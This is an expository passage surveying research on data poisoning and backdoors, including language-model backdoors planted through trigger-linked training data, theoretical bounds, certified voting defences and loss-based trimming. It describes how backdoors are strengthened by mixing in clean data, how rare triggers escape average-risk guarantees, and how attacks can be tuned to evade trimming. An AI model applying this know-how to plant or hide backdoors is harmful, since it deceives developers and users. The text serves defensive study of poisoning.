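Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all in reply to a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered 72% of questions from Michael in German and none of those from other users.

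Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model links the German habit to the name because the clean lists show the same task without either. In the poisoned data, the task and the name always appear together, so those examples alone don't show which of the two the habit goes with. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent at 0% and 100%. A smaller poisoned share can therefore be more dangerous than a larger one, although a minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary.

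The corrupted share does matter for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corruption affects a language model's perplexity on clean text, without looking for backdoors. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of ε. In a smooth problem that power should be 2, because the fitted parameters shift in proportion to ε and the risk, which is flat at its minimum, rises with the square of that shift. The measured power was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare examples with extreme values. Diluting the corruption with clean data reduces this kind of damage.

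### Why the guarantees still hold

The guarantees in earlier sections bound risk, which is an average over clean inputs. If the 2ε limit from the previous section applied to the 13-billion-parameter model, with ε at 0.00016%, the model could be wrong on 0.00032% of clean inputs, or about one in 300,000. If the trigger is rarer than that in clean inputs, the model can misbehave every time the trigger appears and still meet the limit. More clean data would tighten the limit, but the adversary can choose a rarer trigger.

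A bound of 0.1% on the corrupted share would have been valid for all 72 of Souly and colleagues' models, but it would not have helped against the backdoor. This is because after training, the adversary decides when the trigger appears, and an average over clean inputs gives almost no weight to the inputs the adversary will use.

### When the adversary knows the test case

One way to strengthen the theory is to let the adversary target a particular case. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) notes that classic work considered only adversaries who want to raise the overall error rate. In the newer model, the adversary sees the training set and the one case the classifier must judge, then overwrites a share ε of the training examples. The error is the chance that the adversary can cause a mistake on a randomly drawn case.

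Suppose ten rare types of patient each make up 1% of all patients, and the diagnosis for one type tells us nothing about the others. Let ε be 1%. An adversary who doesn't know which patient comes next can make most of the labels wrong for about two types, which gives an error of about 2%. If the adversary does know, they can falsify all the labels for that patient's type, so all ten types are vulnerable and the error is 10%. Diagnosing every rare patient by coin toss would only reduce the error to 5%.

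Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) that the smallest achievable error is of order vε, where v is the VC dimension (10 in the example), if some candidate classifier is always right on clean data. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody had shown in 2021 that learning is possible if ε shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, but not what the error is for a fixed ε. The result guarantees little for large neural networks, because their VC dimension typically grows with the number of parameters. With billions of parameters, vε exceeds 1 even if ε is a millionth.

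If no candidate is always right, a deterministic classifier can fail almost completely. Suppose a learner must predict the next toss of a fair coin after seeing 10,000 tosses, and an adversary who knows the next result may change 100 of those 10,000. The number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, so the adversary can nearly always make the wrong side the majority. A learner that predicts the majority side is then wrong about 98% of the time, although the best possible error without an adversary is 50%. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has this kind of weakness.

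Randomness helps by making the prediction change gradually. The learner can predict heads with a probability that rises steadily from 0, when 40% of the tosses are heads, to 1, when 60% are. Changing 1% of the tosses now changes this probability by only 5 percentage points, so the error on the fair coin is 55%. However, on clean data from a slightly biased coin, the learner sometimes predicts the less likely side, which raises its error by at most 2.5 percentage points.

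A wider range would reduce the adversary's influence but add more error. The best width is of order √ε, which makes the extra error of order √ε too. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that for general problems the smallest achievable extra error is of order √(vε), up to logarithmic factors. With v = 10 and ε = 0.1%, that order is 10%, compared with 1% when some candidate is always right. Their learner picks a candidate at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the candidate's training error rises. A learner can reach the same order even if the adversary sees its random numbers in advance.

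These results don't fully cover backdoors, because the adversary knows the test case but can't alter it. The error is also still an average over clean cases, which may never include an input with a trigger added.

### Certificates for a number of examples

A guarantee can apply to each input rather than to an average. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each, and takes a vote among the networks. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding or deleting one doesn't move any others. Each addition or deletion therefore affects only one network and changes at most one vote.

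Suppose 25 networks classify a picture of a traffic sign, and 17 vote for "stop", 6 for "yield" and 2 for "speed limit". If an adversary changes five votes from "stop" to "yield", "stop" still wins by 12 to 11, but a sixth change would reverse the result. Adding or deleting a training example affects at most one network, so the prediction is certified against any five additions or deletions. Overwriting an example counts as a deletion and an addition, and may affect two networks, so the certificate covers only two overwritten examples.

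The certificate doesn't depend on where the picture came from, so it also applies to a picture with a trigger. If the adversary planted at most five examples, the networks' vote would have produced the same answer without them. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, and it is small or absent when the vote is close.

In Levine and Feizi's tests, at least half of the MNIST test images were classified correctly, with a guarantee that the prediction would withstand more than 500 added or deleted training images. For the harder CIFAR-10 images, the number was only nine. Splitting the data into more parts produces more votes but leaves each network less to learn from. If only labels can be wrong, every network can use all the images, and only the labels need to be divided. For CIFAR-10, this raised the number from nine additions or deletions to more than 300 changed labels.

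Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the best learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. For example, if recognizing a truck takes 500 clean images and the training set has 50,000, the limit is on the order of 100. They proved this for several simple problems. If the conjecture holds in general, voting is close to the best possible defence, provided the networks learn efficiently. Better data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) doubled the number of poisoned examples that voting was certified to tolerate on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of German traffic signs.

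The conjecture is compatible with the near-constant number of poisoned documents in the language model experiments. N/n grows with the dataset, but it describes the best possible defence, and Souly and colleagues used ordinary training. A voting defence could in principle tolerate more poisoned documents as the dataset grows. However, developers usually add data to get a better model. If a model needs its entire dataset to reach the desired quality, n is close to N and the tolerable number of poisoned documents is close to one.

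In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended voting to models that write text. One changed token alters the input for every later token, so certificates for separate tokens can't simply be combined. Many altered outputs are also harmless, such as one with a different opening word, so they also calculate how many changes it would take to produce a specific harmful output. In the traffic sign example, six changed votes are enough to replace "stop" with "yield", but making "speed limit" win takes eight, so someone worried only about that answer can tolerate seven.

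They certified an agent's choice of software tools against changes to up to 0.5% of the fine-tuning data. In tests with backdoor attacks, voting reduced the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is the extra computation when the model is in use, since every network in the ensemble has to run. The certificates also cover only the data used after pretraining. If all the networks start from the same pretrained model and it already has a backdoor, every vote may be wrong.

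Voting doesn't protect average accuracy against every small attack. The majority votes studied by Larsen and colleagues can lose their advantage over ERM when a few correctly labelled examples are added, though this does much less harm than a backdoor.

### Trimming against a watermark

Some evidence suggests that a method using only an upper bound on the corrupted share can stop a backdoor. Shen and Sanghavi tested iterative trimming, which repeatedly discards the examples with the highest loss and retrains, on a published attack against CIFAR-10 classifiers. In each test, the training set contained about 250 images with a small watermark and a false label. Ordinary training produced a network that was about 90% accurate on normal images but gave the false label to 97.50% of watermarked test images.

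The method was set to remove 2% of the data, or about 1,000 images. That was four times the number of poisoned images, so the bound was valid but loose. The attack's success rate fell from 97.50% to 0.10%, and accuracy on normal images changed by at most 0.01 percentage points. In three more tests with other watermarks or classes, the success rate fell from at least 96% to at most 1.3%.

Trimming has no guarantee against such an attack. It worked because the network learned the watermarked images late, as it does with wrong labels. Trimming performed poorly unless Shen and Sanghavi cut the first rounds of training short. They leave open why poisoned examples have high early losses in neural networks and when they do not.

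The attack also came from earlier work and was not designed to evade trimming. An adversary who expects trimming can try to plant examples that the network learns as quickly as clean ones. In the Sever experiments, attacks tuned to defeat loss-based removal succeeded. The number lists of Clarke and colleagues might evade trimming without tuning. A copy of the same model wrote them, so their losses would probably not be unusually high, and training on them alone revealed nothing.

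Scale makes trimming harder too. Removing 2% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data to catch 420,000 poisoned tokens would discard 5.2 billion tokens, including much rare but useful text. Trimming a smaller share would spare more of that text, but would work only if the poisoned documents had some of the highest losses in the dataset.
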